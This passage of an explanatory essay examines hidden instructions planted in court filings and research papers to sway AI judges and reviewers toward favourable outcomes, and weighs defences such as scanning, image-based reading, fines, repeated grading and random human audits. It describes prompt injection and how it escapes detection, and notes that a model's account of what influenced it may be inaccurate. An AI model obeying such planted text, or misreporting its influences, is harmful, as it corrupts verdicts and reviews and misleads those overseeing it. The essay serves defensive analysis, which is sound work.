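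A court that doesn't use AI to review filings may still use it on other documents. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) reports that Spader cited the Pará decision and read it in a translation by Google's Gemini. That decision quotes the lawyers' instruction, so Gemini had to translate the instruction without obeying it.

Neither case shows what would have happened if a vulnerable system had read the hidden text and nobody had noticed. 404 Media came close to testing this when it gave Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against him and, when asked, replied that it had noticed the hidden text and ignored it. This is mildly reassuring, but the test was informal, and a model's account of what influenced it may be wrong. Repeated runs with and without the hidden text would be better evidence.

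### Papers written for a machine reviewer

Academics had used the same trick a year earlier. *In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines—literally* (Ward, 2026) cites a July 2025 report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, which found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to write only positive reviews. The papers came from 14 institutions in eight countries.

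In peer review, other specialists read a paper and advise whether a journal or conference should publish it. They are supposed to do this themselves, and the instruction would work only on a reviewer who had handed the job to a chatbot. One author defended it as a trap for lazy reviewers. The defence has the same weakness as Elliott's, because a trap that gives its author a good review when it works is hard to tell from cheating.

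The author still has a legitimate complaint. A reviewer who secretly relies on a chatbot also breaks the rules, and a researcher whose paper is carelessly rejected has little chance of proving it. A conference could address both problems by banning authors from hiding instructions in papers and checking reviewers itself, since its organisers gain nothing from a favourable review of any particular paper.

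Hidden text is probably the smaller danger in peer review, since it is easy to remove once people know to look for it. An author can also submit a draft to the chatbots that reviewers are likely to use, revise it in response to their criticisms, and repeat until their reviews are favourable. Often this will improve the paper. But if the chatbots tend to overrate confident claims or long lists of experiments, researchers will learn to include them, and no rule forbids a confident tone. Other scientists may take years to find out that a result is wrong, and there is no ground truth for whether a paper was interesting enough to publish.

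### People can be corrupted too

Defenders of automated judgement can fairly reply that human judges are also open to flattery, bribery and deception. Two Pennsylvania judges, exposed in 2009, had taken about $2.8 million from people connected with private juvenile detention centres, and one of the judges had sent children there for trivial offences. The state's supreme court threw out thousands of convictions, whereas none of the hidden instructions described here is known to have changed a verdict.

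Part of that difference may be due to how the cases came to light. Courts find failed instructions more easily than successful ones, because a successful one produces a plausible draft that nobody has a reason to examine further. The absence of known victims is therefore weak evidence that there are none, though it is still a reason not to treat hidden text as a proven disaster for the courts.

Bribing a human judge is also harder and riskier than hiding an instruction for an automated one. The briber must find a willing judge, may approach one who reports him, and can leave a trail when he pays. A hidden instruction costs almost nothing, needs no accomplice, and can be copied unchanged into a thousand documents. Flattery is harder to reuse, because a phrase that pleases one judge may irritate the next.

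The reply is strongest where human judges are already corrupt or easily charmed, because a machine that resists 90% of crude attempts to game it might be an improvement on them. It is much weaker as a defence of replacing thousands of reasonably honest judges with one system, because that would give anyone trying to manipulate verdicts a single large target instead of many small ones.

### How far the defences hold

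Detection works better against hidden instructions than against any other kind of gaming. There is hardly any honest reason to put text that readers can't see in a court filing, so officials don't need to debate whether a particular example is acceptable. Software can also search old documents. Bonin (2026) reports in *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* that Brazil's Superior Court of Justice scanned nearly six million filings and flagged 116, of which human analysts confirmed 40.

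That is about one confirmed case in every 150,000 filings. Human analysts confirmed only about one in three of the flagged documents, so a court that relied on the software alone could have wrongly punished many people. The true number may be higher than 40, because a scan finds only the kinds of concealment that its designers thought of.

The same court had announced a police inquiry in May. Correio Braziliense's *STJ abre investigação sobre fraude para manipular IA da corte* (2026) reports that, according to the court's president, its AI system, STJ Logos, contained specific commands to stop these tricks from working. That is the court's own assessment, and its records would not include attempts it didn't recognise. Sagin, who chairs the Mato Grosso bar association's AI committee, is more sceptical about the country's courts in general. Judging by the public evidence, he thinks that most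 rely on human review rather than filters, and that no AI system is immune.

A court can go further and have its software read only an image of each page, so that it gets what a person would see. Sagin observes that few systems do this, because extracting the text directly is usually easier. Reading images would defeat invisible text but not visible flattery, padding or slanted argument. Lawyers have always used these on human judges too, and a filter can't remove them without removing advocacy.

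**Penalties** depend on detection. If a trick raises a claimant's chance of winning by five percentage points, it is worth 5% of the claim, and a fine of 10% of the claim cancels that gain only if the chance of getting caught is at least one in two. Lawyers also risk suspension from practice, but someone like Elliott has no licence to lose. Fines also vary widely. *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* (Pontes, 2026) reports that Brazil's Supreme Court fined a lawyer R$5,000 for hidden commands in a petition. That is about 6% of the fine in Pará. The lawyer had admitted it and blamed his "anguish", according to *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* (Macia, 2026).

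**Several raters** help if they are different enough that a trick designed for one fails on another. Copies of one model don't provide this, since they tend to repeat each other's errors. Deng and colleagues ran their grader ten times on each answer and passed the answer to a person unless enough of the runs agreed. They tried this with two possible marks, right and wrong, and with five categories:

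| Marks available | Agreement required | Share the model graded | Accuracy on that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Lowest | 98.2% | 77.4% |
| Two | Highest | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Five | Lowest | 92.8% | 59.3% |
| Five | Highest | 54% | 64.1% |

With five categories, the strictest setting cut the model's wrong marks from about 38 in every 100 answers to about 19, but people had to mark 46 of the 100 instead of 7. Even where the runs agreed most strongly, more than a third of the marks were wrong. Checking for agreement would also miss a trick that works every time, because the runs would all agree.

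**Human reading** caught Elliott, but a reader can't see hidden text on the page or detect its effect from the machine's summary alone. The reader has to compare the summary with the original, or at least form a view of the original before looking at the summary. Someone who does this can also notice gaming that no filter would catch, such as an elegant essay with no substance.

No court or exam board could have people read every document in full, so it would have to choose some at random. If people read 5% of documents and always recognise the trick, somebody who uses it once has a 95% chance of escaping. But if the same trick appears in 40 documents, the chance that readers catch at least one is about 87% (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). Random reading therefore protects much better against a trick that tutors or law firms sell widely than against a lone cheat. Once readers have found one example, software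 can search the rest of the archive for others like it.

Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees court administration, proposed combining several of these defences in its *Nota Técnica N. 2635739 de 09 de junho de 2026* (2026), a note on preventing, detecting and auditing hidden commands. Together, the defences should make hidden text manageable for courts willing to pay for them. They would help less with an art prize or a moral-advice service, where people game the rater mostly through content anyone can see, and the organisers may never agree on which entries did so.
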